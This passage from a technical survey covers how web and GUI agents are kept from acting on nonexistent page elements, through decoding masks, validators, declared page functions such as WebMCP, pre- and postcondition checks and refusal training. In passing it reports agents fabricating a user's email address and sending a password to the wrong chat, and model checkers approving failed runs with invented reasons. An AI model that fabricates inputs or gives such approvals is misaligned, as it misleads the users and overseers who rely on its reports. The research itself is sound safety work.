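The strictest mechanism works inside the model's text generation. A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a character) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Restricted decoding removes the tokens that can't lead to a valid output before the choice takes place. Let $L(o_t)$ be the set of labels in the current snapshot, each followed by an end marker, and let $y$ be the part of the label written so far. The permitted next tokens are

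$$A(y) = \{v : yv \text{ is the beginning of some label in } L(o_t)\},$$

and the masked probability of token $v$ is

$$p'(v \mid y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v \mid y)}{\sum_{u \in A(y)} p(u \mid y)} & \text{if } v \in A(y), \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An invented page has five elements, labelled 7, 12, 15, 31 and 38, and a model writes its choice of label one digit at a time. The user has asked it to press Submit, but there is no Submit button, and the model leans towards writing 57. Its probabilities for the first digit include 0.70 for 5, 0.15 for 3, 0.09 for 1 and 0.01 for 7. No label begins with 5, so the mask removes that digit. The probabilities of the permitted digits sum to 0.25, and rescaling turns them into 0.60 for 3, 0.36 for 1 and 0.04 for 7.

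Suppose that after a 3 the model gives 1 probability 0.30 and 8 probability 0.10, and that after a 1 it gives 2 probability 0.80 and 5 probability 0.10. The mask rescales these probabilities too. The table compares the result with what the software would get by computing the probability of each complete label and rescaling once at the end.

| Label | Element | Without a mask | Masked digit by digit | Rescaled as whole labels |
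|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | link "Home" | 0.010 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 12 | textbox "Postcode" | 0.072 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 15 | button "Gift options" | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 31 | button "Save address" | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 38 | link "Cancel" | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The model can't produce 57 under either method. But masking digit by digit makes "Save address" the most likely action, even though the model assigned a higher probability to the Postcode box's whole label. The first digit 3 had a high probability mainly because of labels that don't exist, such as 32 or 35, and masking moved their probability to 31 and 38. Software can avoid this by scoring whole labels or by making each label a single token.

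The five labels together had a probability of only 0.151 before the mask. The model put about 85% of its probability on something that wasn't on the page, but the masked output is a confident-looking press of a real button. A developer who can read the probabilities can log the labels' total before the mask and pause the agent when it is low. With many hosted models, developers cannot read or edit the full probabilities and depend on whatever restrictions the provider supports.

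Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan (2026), in *HobbyLM*, tested restricted decoding on a closely related problem. They taught a 500-million-parameter language model to call functions by writing out a function name, argument names and values. Their decoder allowed only existing function and argument names but did not restrict the values. On 400 held-out examples, the rate of invented parameters fell from 3.8% to zero, while the share of calls that exactly matched the reference answer stayed at 38.5%.

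The restriction kept the model to valid options but did not change how often its calls were correct. Ganesan and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to a valid but wrong function or to a value in a different form from the reference, such as "us" for "US". Some of those formatting errors might be harmless in practice. The model is also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might choose correctly more often among the options the decoder allows.

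A simpler program can let the model write any action and check its target afterwards. If the target isn't in $E(o_t)$, the validator rejects the action and prompts the model for another. This works with any hosted model but requires an extra call for each rejection. The rejections are also useful because they show when the model tried to act on something that isn't on the page, which masking hides.

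Ganesan and colleagues use such a check when they make training data for an agent that operates Windows programs. The agent reads the accessibility tree as text and identifies its target by name and type. The tree is limited to 45 elements because longer lists often overflowed the model's 2,048-token input. Google's Gemini wrote the instructions for the training examples. A program then compared each example's action with the tree, rejected actions on absent elements and corrected wrong control types. The model therefore learned only from actions on real elements, but Ganesan and colleagues don't describe a check that runs while the agent is working.

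They report zero parameter hallucination for this agent too. In the function-calling test, that measure seems to concern argument names. A button's name is a value, so the zero probably doesn't mean that the agent never names an absent button. On screens from real applications, it got 91% of values right, and some of the wrong ones may have been invented.

Automatically correcting an invalid action can be worse than rejecting it. When Ganesan and colleagues' model writes an unknown function name, their deployed software replaces it with the closest valid name. This fixes a misspelling, but if the model made up the function, the software runs a different one without reporting the change to the model. The equivalent on a web page would be replacing a click on a nonexistent "Save draft" button with a click on "Save and send".

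All of these mechanisms need to let the agent decline tasks the page can't fulfil, because an agent that must choose from a list of real actions will otherwise take one even when none fits. Mind2Web included a "none of these" option, and BreakingWeb has a command for reporting that a task is impossible. Ganesan and colleagues' software has no such option when it supplies functions. It begins the model's reply with an opening bracket, which forces the model to make a call. They chose this because their model couldn't learn both to make calls and to decline. It declined in only 15.3% of test cases where no function fitted. Further training on longer conversations raised that to 90.7%, but its score on simple calls fell from 22.7% to 0.7%.

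### Pages built from callable parts

So far the agent's software has had to work out from the DOM what a user can do on the page, which the people who build the site already know. Lù, Kamath and colleagues argued in *Build the Web for Agents, Not Agents for the Web* (2025) for an "agentic web interface", one made for agents rather than for people. *CI4A* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) accepts the idea but objects that it came without a concrete protocol that fits how developers now build websites, and proposes such a protocol.

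Developers usually take elements such as date pickers and sortable tables from a component library. Qiu and colleagues modified one of these libraries, Ant Design, which is common in business software, so that 23 types of component each provide a description with three parts, $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{M} \rangle$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the component's current state, read from its data rather than its appearance. $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of functions, such as setValue for a form field, sort for a table or navigateTo for a menu. $\mathcal{M}$ gives the rules for calling them, including the type of each parameter, the permitted values and any required fields.

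Each component adds itself to a registry when it appears on the page and removes itself when it disappears. The agent's software goes through the DOM and replaces each registered component's part of the tree with the component's description. To set a date, the model calls setValue on the date picker with "2025-12-31" instead of finding the right cell in a calendar. Before the call runs, the registry checks that the parameters are valid and that the component is enabled and still exists. If a check fails, the model gets a structured error.

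A component's state can give an agent information that a list of references lacks. In a nested menu for choosing a province, a city and a district, an ordinary agent first sees only the provinces. It has to click one to see its cities and click again to see the districts, and at each level it may guess what comes next. The component's state contains the whole tree of options from the start. With it, Qiu and colleagues' agent, Eous, needed 1.1 steps on average instead of 4.2, and accuracy rose from 74% to 100%.

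For a wider test, they rebuilt WebArena pages with Ant Design components and gave several agents 182 tasks. All the agents in this table ran on GPT-5 except MidScene, which ran on ByteDance's Seed-1.8.

| Agent | Input | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena's basic agent | accessibility tree | 26.4% | 10.0 |
| AgentOccam | accessibility tree | 69.2% | 9.4 |
| AgentOccam | tree and screenshot | 70.3% | 10.4 |
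| MidScene | screenshot | 61.5% | 13.0 |
| Eous with component functions | accessibility tree | 75.3% | 4.2 |
| Eous with component functions | screenshot | 86.3% | 4.7 |

The number of steps drops sharply because one call replaces several clicks. The gain in success is harder to interpret. With the accessibility tree, Eous solved about 11 more of the 182 tasks than AgentOccam, which could be due to chance. The gap between the two agents' best versions is about 29 tasks, which chance would rarely produce. But the component functions may not explain all of it, because Eous also plans, decides and reviews in its own way, and Qiu and colleagues compare it with other agents, not with a version of Eous that lacks those functions. The rebuilt pages may also have hurt the other agents, because the new components made the accessibility tree about a third deeper.

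The experiments measured success and steps, and did not count invented elements. Eous prefers declared functions but is not limited to them, since it falls back on ordinary clicking and typing when no function fits or a call fails. The component functions add to its action space, so a developer would still have to restrict its clicks to known references.

Qiu and colleagues say that owners of sites that already use Ant Design would have almost no work to do, because they could swap in the modified library without changing the site's own code. The library's maintainers would have to do the work instead, and Qiu and colleagues concede that adapting each library by hand is laborious. A site built with another library gets no benefit until someone adapts that library. They suggest that an agent could one day inject similar functions into such a site while visiting it, but the agent's software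 would then again have to guess what the page can do.

### WebMCP

Browser makers are trying to build declared functions into the web itself. WebMCP, a proposed browser interface, lets a page register JavaScript functions for agents. Each function has a name, a plain-language description and usually a schema that lists its inputs and their types. An agent gets the current page's functions from the browser and calls one, and the page's own code runs in the user's logged-in session.

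A demonstration in Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* uses a widget for booking a consultation. An agent reading the page would have to interpret more than 40 DOM nodes, but the page also declares three functions that the agent can call instead. When the user asks for Tuesday at 2 pm, the agent calls bookSlot with a date, a time, a name and an email address, without looking for a button. Chrome for Developers (2026) expects the explicit schemas to reduce hallucination and misunderstanding, but gives no measurements.

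An agent limited to known actions could still invent their inputs, such as the email address. All four inputs of bookSlot are required, so an agent that doesn't know the user's address has an incentive to make one up, as Invariant Labs' agent did on the contact form. Checking the input against the schema can confirm that it has the form of an email address, but not that the address belongs to the user.

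In December 2026 WebMCP is still an experiment. Its specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, is a draft and is not on the W3C standards track. *Intent to Experiment* (2026), a notice from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, set out a trial for versions 149 to 156 in which sites can sign up to use the feature with ordinary visitors. It estimated a general release in version 157. According to the unofficial community guide *WebMCP*, by 5 November Microsoft's Edge was also running a trial, ChatGPT's desktop app supported the feature, and the makers of Firefox and Safari had not settled their positions on it. The sign-up page for Microsoft's *WebMCP* trial listed an end date of 17 November.

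Early adopters have had to keep rewriting their code. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, lists functions that the group removed or replaced during the year and notes that the whole interface moved from one browser object to another. The Chromium project also sees a risk that sites will have to duplicate functions that already drive their visible pages. A lighter version would need only a few extra attributes on an existing form, but the draft specification from spring 2026 left that part unwritten.

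Some sites may not want to declare actions for agents. Nabors contrasts Shopify, which is experimenting with WebMCP for shopping agents, with Amazon, which sued Perplexity in November 2025 over purchases made through Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon won an injunction but lost it on appeal in August 2026, and the case continues. A shop that earns money from adverts and suggested extras has a reason to prefer visitors who look at its pages. An agent also has to open a page to learn whether the page declares any actions, so it must still be able to browse in the ordinary way.

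When a site does declare functions, the agent has to trust the declaration. The specification's registration steps check that the name is new and well formed, that the description isn't empty, and that the browser can convert the schema to text. No step compares the description with what the function does. Nor does any step check that a function labeled read-only really is, though an agent might use that label to decide whether to ask the user before calling the function. Google's example extension for testing WebMCP always trusts these labels.

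A declaration can also go out of date by accident. A function stays on the page's list until the page's code removes it, so if a developer forgets that step, a "check out" function can still be listed after the basket it was written for is gone. CI4A handles this better because each component removes its own entry when it leaves the page.

Agents should treat a function's reply with the same caution. The community guide's sample function adds an item to a to-do list. It waits for the site's own code to finish, then returns "Added" with the item's text. If that code raises an error, the function stops before replying. But if the server rejects the item and the site's code ignores the rejection, the agent still receives "Added".

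## The view that every assumption should be checked against the live page

People who favour checking want agents to compare their assumptions with the live page at every step. When a page's function returns "Added", for example, the agent would look at the to-do list to see whether the item is there. They treat a plan as a set of guesses about pages the agent hasn't seen yet, and consider a guess safe if the agent tests it before taking a step that depends on it. A plan to buy a book assumes that the shop has the book in stock and that the basket starts empty. Either guess can be false, but the mistake does little harm if the agent discovers it before paying.

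Unlike a limit to known elements, a check can test any state that the page displays, such as whose chat is open.

Imperfect checks still help. Suppose an agent makes a false assumption at 5% of its steps, independently of the other steps. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one false assumption is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. If checks catch four out of five false assumptions and the agent recovers each time, the rate of uncorrected ones falls to 1% per step, and the chance of at least one over 20 steps falls to about 0.18.

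The terms come from program verification, as Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) explain in *StateMirror*, a study of coding agents. A precondition must be true before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition must be true afterwards. For a web agent, these conditions apply to each action on the page instead of a piece of code.

### The cycle

The procedure below combines parts that different systems use.

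```
For each step of the plan:
1. Write down the preconditions P, the target e and the expected effect Q.
2. Take a fresh snapshot.
3. Find e again in that snapshot.
4. If P is false, or e is missing or has two matches: refuse and replan.
   If P is unknown: scroll, open a menu or wait, then return to line 2.
   Otherwise: act.
5. Take another snapshot and compare it with Q.
6. If Q is true: continue with the next step.
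   If Q is unknown: wait, then return to line 5.
   If Q is false: retry if a repeat would do no harm, otherwise replan.
After a set number of waits or retries, stop and tell the user.
```

The agent writes down the expected effect before it acts because an agent that defines success afterwards can accept whatever the page shows.

*On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (2025) describes simple versions of lines 3 to 5 for agents that run software tests. Before an action, a readiness check determines whether the elements the action needs are on the page. After the action, an "observe" step reports whether the page changed.

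Replanning can mean going back to an earlier page. *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does this. After each action, a model decides whether to continue or go back, and if so, to which page. On two sets of tasks on live websites, this raised the rate of full success by 2 to 6 percentage points for two large open models. But the software goes back by reopening the earlier page's address, which can't unsend a message or cancel an order. The agent has to catch the problem at line 4 before it takes an action like that.

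### Opening the right chat

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, an agent sent Mark's password to Mike because it acted as if it had switched chats. Here is the cycle for an agent in the same position. The right-hand column shows what would happen if the agent skipped lines 5 and 6 of the first step.

| Line | Opening Mark's chat | Writing to Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target: the link "Mark Johnson". Effect: the heading reads "Mark Johnson". | Precondition: the heading reads "Mark Johnson". Target: the message box. Effect: the box contains the message. |
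| 2 | The snapshot shows Mike's chat. | The snapshot still shows Mike's chat. |
| 3 | The link is there, once. | The message box is there, once. |
| 4 | The agent tries to click the link. | The heading reads "Mike Chen", so the agent refuses to type. |
| 5 | The heading still reads "Mike Chen". | |
| 6 | The effect is false. Another click would do no harm, so the agent retries. | |

Comparing the heading with the expected name after the click is the first check that stops the error. If the agent skips this check, the precondition on typing stops the error one step later.

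Whether the check catches the error depends on how the agent words its conditions. "The page changed" would be enough to detect this failed click, which changed nothing, but it would also be met if a click opened a third person's chat. "The message appears in the conversation" would be met even if the message went to the wrong chat, and Mike would already have the password by then.

### Exact checks and checks that can raise false alarms

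Some of the most detailed measurements come from outside the browser. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested checks on shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) and on edits to program files. Althoubi distinguishes a clean failure, where the action has no effect and the agent can try again, from a silent failure, where the action has the wrong effect and no error is reported. The checks are meant to turn silent failures into clean ones by refusing doubtful actions before they run.

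For shell commands, the verifier checks whether the syntax is valid, the named program is installed, and the program accepts the given options. It can determine the first two exactly. For the third, it extracts a list of options from the program's help text, and that list may be incomplete. For example, the search program grep accepts the British spelling `--colour`, so a verifier whose list omits it would reject a valid command.

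Althoubi tested the verifier on 1,986 valid commands and four equally large groups of invalid ones.

| Checks in use | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program name | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, program name and options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but ignoring the most ambiguous kind of option | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The exact checks never flag a valid command, so Althoubi lets them block a command. A failed option check only produces a warning, which the agent can override. In a test with 482 programs, a check took a median of 2.55 milliseconds once the option lists were ready.

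The figure of 50% follows from how Althoubi built the test. Two of the four groups contain bad syntax or nonexistent programs, and the verifier finds these with the same tools that defined them as invalid. Real agents may make a different mix of errors. Similarly, ignoring ambiguous options caused no missed errors because none of the invalid commands used such options. Althoubi also tried 42 commands from an Anthropic Claude model, but all were valid, so they can't be used to estimate how many real errors the verifier would catch.

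The experiment on file edits is relevant to line 3 of the cycle. An edit can identify its place by line number or by quoting the text it replaces. When Althoubi shifted the files by one line, edits by line number silently damaged 99.1% of the files. Edits that had to match the quoted text exactly were never applied in the wrong place, though they often failed to apply. A web agent faces the same choice when it looks for its target again. A position such as "the third button" can come to refer to a different button without warning, but an agent that looks for a button by name will notice if it is gone.

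Pages often contain near-matches, such as several "Add to cart" buttons. Althoubi's guard for file edits accepts an inexact match only if its similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds the runner-up's by 0.20. The guard made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51% of single edits to files that had changed, while a looser matcher applied 98% and put about 2% in the wrong place.

Shan and colleagues tested similar checks on real errors by coding agents. Their program identifies an action's assumptions, such as that a file exists, and checks them against the project. If it can't tell whether an assumption holds, it allows the action. In a test on 2,508 actions, 94% of those it flagged were invalid, and it caught 72% of all invalid actions. In a live test on 79 tasks, blocking the flagged actions cut the agent's time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 tasks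 with or without blocking, probably because most of the blocked actions would have failed with an error message anyway.

On a web page, code can check exactly whether a reference is in the snapshot, whether a button is disabled, or whether a heading reads "Mark Johnson". Deciding whether a button labelled "Continue" will place the order takes judgement. The programs by Althoubi and by Shan and colleagues derive their conditions from the form of the action. Judged by its form, typing into Mike's message box assumes only that the box exists, so both programs would have allowed the agent to type the password there. Althoubi accepts this limit and leaves tests and reviewers to determine whether an action is the right one.

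### Checking before a retry

Checking after an action matters most when the agent doesn't know whether the action worked. If an agent presses Pay and the page times out, the payment may have gone through, and pressing again could charge the user twice.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) studied this problem in a simulator where agents call software tools. In one task, the agent creates a customer record, sets the customer's status to active and sends exactly one welcome message. In the other, it records an invoice. The simulator sometimes delays an action's effect, carries out only part of the action, or reports a timeout after the action has succeeded.

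Their software puts a verifier between the agent and the tools. When a tool's response is unclear, the verifier waits and then reads the system's state. It returns true if the intended effect is there, false if it is not, and unknown if the state is inconclusive. The software repeats the action only if the result is false. It also attaches the same identifying key to each attempt, so a server that supports such keys can ignore duplicates.

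Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues ran each task 25 times per setting with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. At the highest fault level, the verifier reduced the share of runs with a duplicate action from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100% even though 20% of runs still had a duplicate, which suggests that the success test did not count every duplicate. The comparison favors the verifier because the baseline agent was instructed to retry without checking.

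In a separate run, they compared three versions on the customer task.

| Version | Task success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, but never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if the effect is missing | about 72% | about 28% |

The version that never retried did at least as well as the full one, so the benefit came from looking at the page before acting again. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues wrote the conditions for both tasks by hand, and they acknowledge that each new task would need its own. They also warn against weak conditions, such as checking only that an invoice row exists, which would accept a row with the wrong amount.

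### Conditions from past failures and written requirements

*ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for generating conditions for web tasks that a user repeats, and tests it on live websites. The agent attempts a task five times, then attempts up to three variations, such as a different date or website, five times each. A language model reads the agent's messages from the failed runs and turns each recurring problem into a condition. If the agent often submitted a form with a required field blank, the condition might be that all required fields are complete before it submits. The successful runs provide the order of the steps and "fallback actions", which describe how the agent got past a difficult step.

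On later runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks each condition against a screenshot taken before or after the step and outputs yes or no. If the condition isn't met, the agent retries up to three times using the fallback actions. If that fails, it reports the failed condition to the user and suggests possible fixes.

The test covered fifteen tasks and their variations.

| What the agent had | Average success |
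|---|---|
| The task only | 24.2% |
| A record of one successful run | 41.4% |
| A plan learned from successful runs | 48.6% |
| The plan with conditions, but no fallback actions | 50.1% |
| The plan with conditions and fallback actions | 70.1% |

Adding conditions to the plan raised success by only 1.5 points, and adding fallback actions raised it by another 20. Liu, Sra and colleagues noticed that agents without fallback actions tended to repeat their first mistake when they retried. The fallback actions depend on the conditions, because the agent uses them when a condition fails, but a check alone does little for an agent that doesn't know another way to complete the step.

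Another GPT-4o judge decided which runs succeeded, using the final three screenshots and the agent's answer. It agreed with a human on 78% of 45 runs. It passed some failed runs and failed some successful ones, so the averages may be roughly right, but small differences in the table mean little. The first attempts needed to prepare a flight search took about 53 minutes if they ran one after another, which is worthwhile only for tasks that a user repeats often.

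When there are no past failures to learn from, a written description of the task can supply the conditions. *WebTestPilot* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tests websites for bugs. The agent divides a written requirement into steps, each with a condition, an action and an expected result, and a language model turns the conditions and results into short programs. After the agent adds a camera to a basket, for instance, the program checks that the earlier items are still there, that the camera's quantity is correct, and that the subtotal has risen by exactly the camera's price.

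Teoh and colleagues tried it on four real web applications that they hosted themselves, with 100 planted bugs. Some bugs removed a button, and others made a click do nothing. The agent found 96% of the bugs, and 96% of its bug reports were correct. A postcondition that detects a dead button during testing would also detect one when an agent is carrying out a user's task. However, the test requirements came mostly from user manuals and described how each feature should behave, whereas a user who asks for "the cheapest camera" leaves most of the expected results unstated.

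### Delays, false refusals and late effects

How long a check takes depends mainly on whether code or a language model does it. In Shan and colleagues' comparison, their program took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per action, while the three language models took between 14.5 and 17.7 seconds. At the models' speed, one check at each of 20 steps would add five or six minutes. These models were reading summaries of software projects, though, and a yes-or-no question about a screenshot should be quicker. Defenders can reply that code should do the routine checks, leaving the model for steps where a mistake would be serious.

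False refusals add up over a long task. If a checker wrongly stops 7% of valid steps, independently of each other, the chance that it interrupts a faultless 20-step task at least once is $1 - 0.93^{20} \approx 0.77$. Althoubi replies that a refusal only wastes a step, whereas a silent error may be permanent. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this from tests on shopping, classified-advert and forum sites. Its checker wrongly rejected the agent's work on 7.4% of tasks, but the agent still succeeded on most of these, and the rejection led to failure on only 0.8%.

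A developer can also set a limit on false alarms. *E-valuator* (2025) applies a statistical test to a checker's scores for an agent's steps to decide when to raise an alarm. The test controls the probability of flagging a run that would have succeeded. A stricter limit usually means missing more real failures, so the developer has to choose which error matters more for the task.

Timing is harder to handle. After an agent presses Save, the new address may take a few seconds to appear, and a snapshot taken too early will show the old one. If the checker treats a delayed change as a failed one, the agent may place a second order or send a second message. A later snapshot avoids this but can miss a confirmation that disappears after a moment. *TutorialGUI* (2026), which tests agents on a desktop application, therefore allows two screenshots after an action. The first, taken immediately, can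 prove that a brief message appeared, and the second shows the application after it has settled. Its checker can return pass, fail or inconclusive.

The third answer only helps if the agent handles it properly. In Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues' published procedure, the software returns "failure" if the answer is still unknown when the attempts run out, even though the action may have succeeded. For a payment, it would be safer to tell the user that the outcome is unknown and ask them to check their bank account.

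### A language model as the checker

Many conditions on a web page are hard to express in code, so developers often check them by asking a language model. The answers can be inconsistent. When Teoh and colleagues showed five models the same screenshot ten times each and asked whether the shopping cart contained only one item, they got seven distinct answers.

Models also tend to approve of what an agent has done, which Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. They had models judge about 1,300 runs on web and desktop tasks. GPT-5 identified 78% of the failed runs as failures, and a small Gemini model identified 34%. Models sometimes invented reasons to accept a flawed run. Asking several times and taking the majority answer made almost no difference, because the errors were mostly in the same direction.

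The bias can make a checker nearly useless during a task. With an ordinary model-based checker, Andrade and colleagues' web agent used 1.5 times as many tokens, and its success rate rose only from 45% to 46%.

Andrade and colleagues' remedy is to prompt the model in two steps. The model is first given only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good solution would involve. It then judges the run against that description. This raised GPT-5's detection of failures from 78% to 87%, and the web agent's success rate to 54%, at 2.2 times the original token use. They found that the method reduces the bias but does not remove it. The method resembles line 1 of the cycle, because the model must write down what it expects before it is shown what happened.

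Defenders of checking also recommend doing it with code wherever possible. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared code with a language model as checkers on 120 computer tasks, using the same checklist for both. The code, which could read the application's exact state, agreed with human judges on 113 tasks, and the language model agreed on 95. An agent on someone else's website, however, can read only what the page contains, so code can confirm that the page shows "Order placed" but not that the shop has recorded the order.

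Even a perfect checker can test only the conditions it is given. When an agent ordered six MacBook Pros without selecting the option "Area international", its reasoning never mentioned the option, so it would probably have left it out of its own list of conditions too. A separate program could derive the conditions from the user's request, as Teoh and colleagues' agent does from a written requirement, and block the click on Order Now until the page shows the option as selected. But that program would still rely on a language model to read the request, and the model could also overlook the option.

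## The view that the model must learn to notice what is missing

Neither limiting the agent's choices nor checking its results changes the model itself. When restricted decoding turned an attempt to press a nonexistent Submit button into a press of "Save address", the model still hadn't detected that the page had no Submit button. People who favour training regard this failure as the underlying fault. They want the model to read the page before it chooses an action, and to report when the element it needs is missing.

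Their argument applies to checks too, because a model often has to write the conditions that the checks test. With the MacBook order, a model that habitually looked for each item in the request might have noticed the missing option without a checker.

### Why training can teach the opposite

Most research on this remedy uses agents that work from screenshots, not from HTML or an accessibility tree. To train such an agent, developers give a model a screenshot and a description such as "the search icon", and the model has to output the element's coordinates. *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a common reward for this task, which depends on whether the answer is correctly formatted and whether the point is inside the element's bounding box. If every screenshot in the training set contains the described element, the model never earns the full reward by answering "it is not here".

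Suppose instead that some examples lack the element, and that a correct refusal earns as much as a correct click. Let $p$ be the probability that the element is on the screen, and $a$ the probability that the model finds it if it is. Clicking earns $pa$ on average and refusing earns $1-p$, so refusing is better when

$$1 - p > pa, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < \frac{1}{1+a}.$$

A model that finds 60% of the elements that are present should refuse whenever the probability $p$ that the requested element is on the screen falls below about 63%. But in a training set without absent elements, $p$ is 1 in every example, so training makes the model refuse less often, even when the evidence on the screen is weak.

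Common tests also include few or no items whose target is missing. ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses screenshots of professional software, has a valid target in all 1,581 items. In OSWorld-G, a similar test on desktop screenshots, the target is absent in 54 of 564 items, so a model that never refuses could still score 90%.

*T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on about 350,000 examples made from video tutorials, leaving out those with an absent target. Accuracy on OSWorld-G rose from 56.9% to 61.5%, but correct refusals on the 54 items without a target fell from three to zero. This drop could be due to chance, and the two models received different prompts. Still, a developer who looked only at the improved overall score would not have known that the fine-tuned model never refused when the target was missing.

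Training data can also contain invented elements. Xie and colleagues warn that the models used to label screenshots often give coordinates for an absent element, for instance by assuming that a close button is in the top right corner. They therefore check each target in up to three passes:

1. A model looks at the whole screenshot, with a prompt that encourages it to propose any plausible match, and reports a location and its confidence.
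2. If the confidence is below 0.6, a second model looks at a small crop around that location and says whether the target is there.
3. If either model says no, the first model looks at the whole screenshot again. This time it reasons step by step, and the prompt tells it that the target is probably absent.

If the third pass also finds nothing, the software removes the click from the training data. In some of these rejected steps, the element really was missing, for example because a menu had already closed. Xie and colleagues saved those steps as examples of when to decline, but they have not yet trained a model on them. They checked the data mainly with automated checks rather than human audits.

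### Lookalikes and absent elements

*Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two errors. In a confusion hallucination, the model picks a lookalike, such as the "Table Tennis" icon instead of "Tennis". In a fabricated hallucination, it gives coordinates for something that isn't on the screen, such as 17 November in a calendar that doesn't show that date.

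Their test, GUI-HalluBench, has 2,000 items from phones, websites and desktop programs, half in English and half in Chinese. The target is absent in about 60% of them. Three models suggested elements that would suit each screen, such as a "Security Lock" among a phone's controls, and a person chose one. Three other people then confirmed it was absent. These requests are closer to mistakes a user might make than the random word pairs in *MIRAGE-Bench*.

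The table shows how often a model found the right element among lookalikes, and how often it refused to locate an element absent from the page.

| Model | Found, English | Refused, English | Found, Chinese | Refused, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 69.4% | 44.8% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o, listing prompt | 50.4% | 70.2% | 46.1% | 68.2% |
| JEDI-7B | 63.3% | 43.5% | 61.3% | 39.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.0% | 62.5% | 67.4% | 63.7% |
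| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.5% | 64.0% | 63.9% | 66.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, listing prompt | 59.8% | 65.0% | 66.2% | 68.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, fine-tuned | 68.6% | 67.9% | 69.7% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% | 67.8% | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, listing prompt | 65.3% | 68.5% | 66.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 69.1% | 74.3% | 71.7% | 76.9% |

JEDI-7B, a model specialized in locating elements, found the right element more often than GPT-4o but refused much less often when the element was absent. This fits the argument that ordinary training discourages refusal. However, the models differ in many other ways, and GUI-Owl-7B, another specialized model, refused almost as often as the general models.

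The listing prompt tells the model to write out every icon and piece of text on the screen with its coordinates, then use that list to find the target. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals in English by only 0.7 points, or about four items. In all four models that Zhang, Jing and colleagues tried, the gain was larger for lookalikes than for refusals, although they write that the benefit is particularly evident for refusals.

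The wording of the prompts may hide some of the benefit. Both the ordinary prompt and the listing prompt require the final output to be coordinates and nothing else, so a model has to disobey the prompt to refuse. The scoring rule also accepts a refusal only if the response contains no coordinates, so a refusal that follows a list of coordinates may not count.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 10,000 examples built around lookalike and absent targets, 20,000 complete lists of elements, and about 1.2 million examples from public datasets. The model's refusals rose by about seven points. They compared the result only with the original model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the lookalike and absent-target examples. The fine-tuned model still failed to refuse in about a quarter of cases where the element was absent, so a developer who needs a guarantee would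 have to limit the agent's choices.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues trace both kinds of hallucination to poor parsing of the screen, because models that list elements accurately also tend to do better on the hallucination items. GPT-4o is an exception, since only 4.3% of the elements it listed on English screens matched a real one, yet its refusal rate was among the highest. A model can apparently detect that an element is missing even if it can't locate everything that is there.

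### Observe, orient, decide, act

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, train the model to describe the screen in words before it chooses an action. They count an action $a$ as a hallucination if the model preferred it to a clearly better action $a^*$, given only what the agent had seen, $x$:

$$\pi(a \mid x) > \pi(a^* \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad Q(x, a^*) - Q(x, a) > \delta.$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an action, $Q$ is the expected result of taking it and then acting as well as possible, and $\delta$ is a tolerance. Nobody can compute $Q$ for a real app, so human experts decide instead. They see only what the agent saw, so the agent is not blamed for missing something it could not observe.

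From the failures of three agents, Jin and colleagues derived eight types of error, four of perception and four of reasoning.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Perception: screen state | starting a task while the page is still loading |
| Perception: element existence | clicking a back arrow that isn't there |
| Perception: element attribute | tapping a slider instead of dragging it |
| Perception: element relation | aiming for a three-dot menu and hitting empty space |
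| Reasoning: instruction | opening the settings when told to click the first slide |
| Reasoning: context | choosing an action that contradicts the agent's own reasoning |
| Reasoning: logic | drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow |
| Reasoning: fact | making up information about the outside world |

Only the second type involves an invented element, and it was not the main weakness of the models Jin and colleagues describe. Most perception errors by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, concerned relations. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a specialist model, was particularly prone to ignoring instructions, and Jin and colleagues suspect its specialised training made it overconfident or caused it to lose earlier skills.

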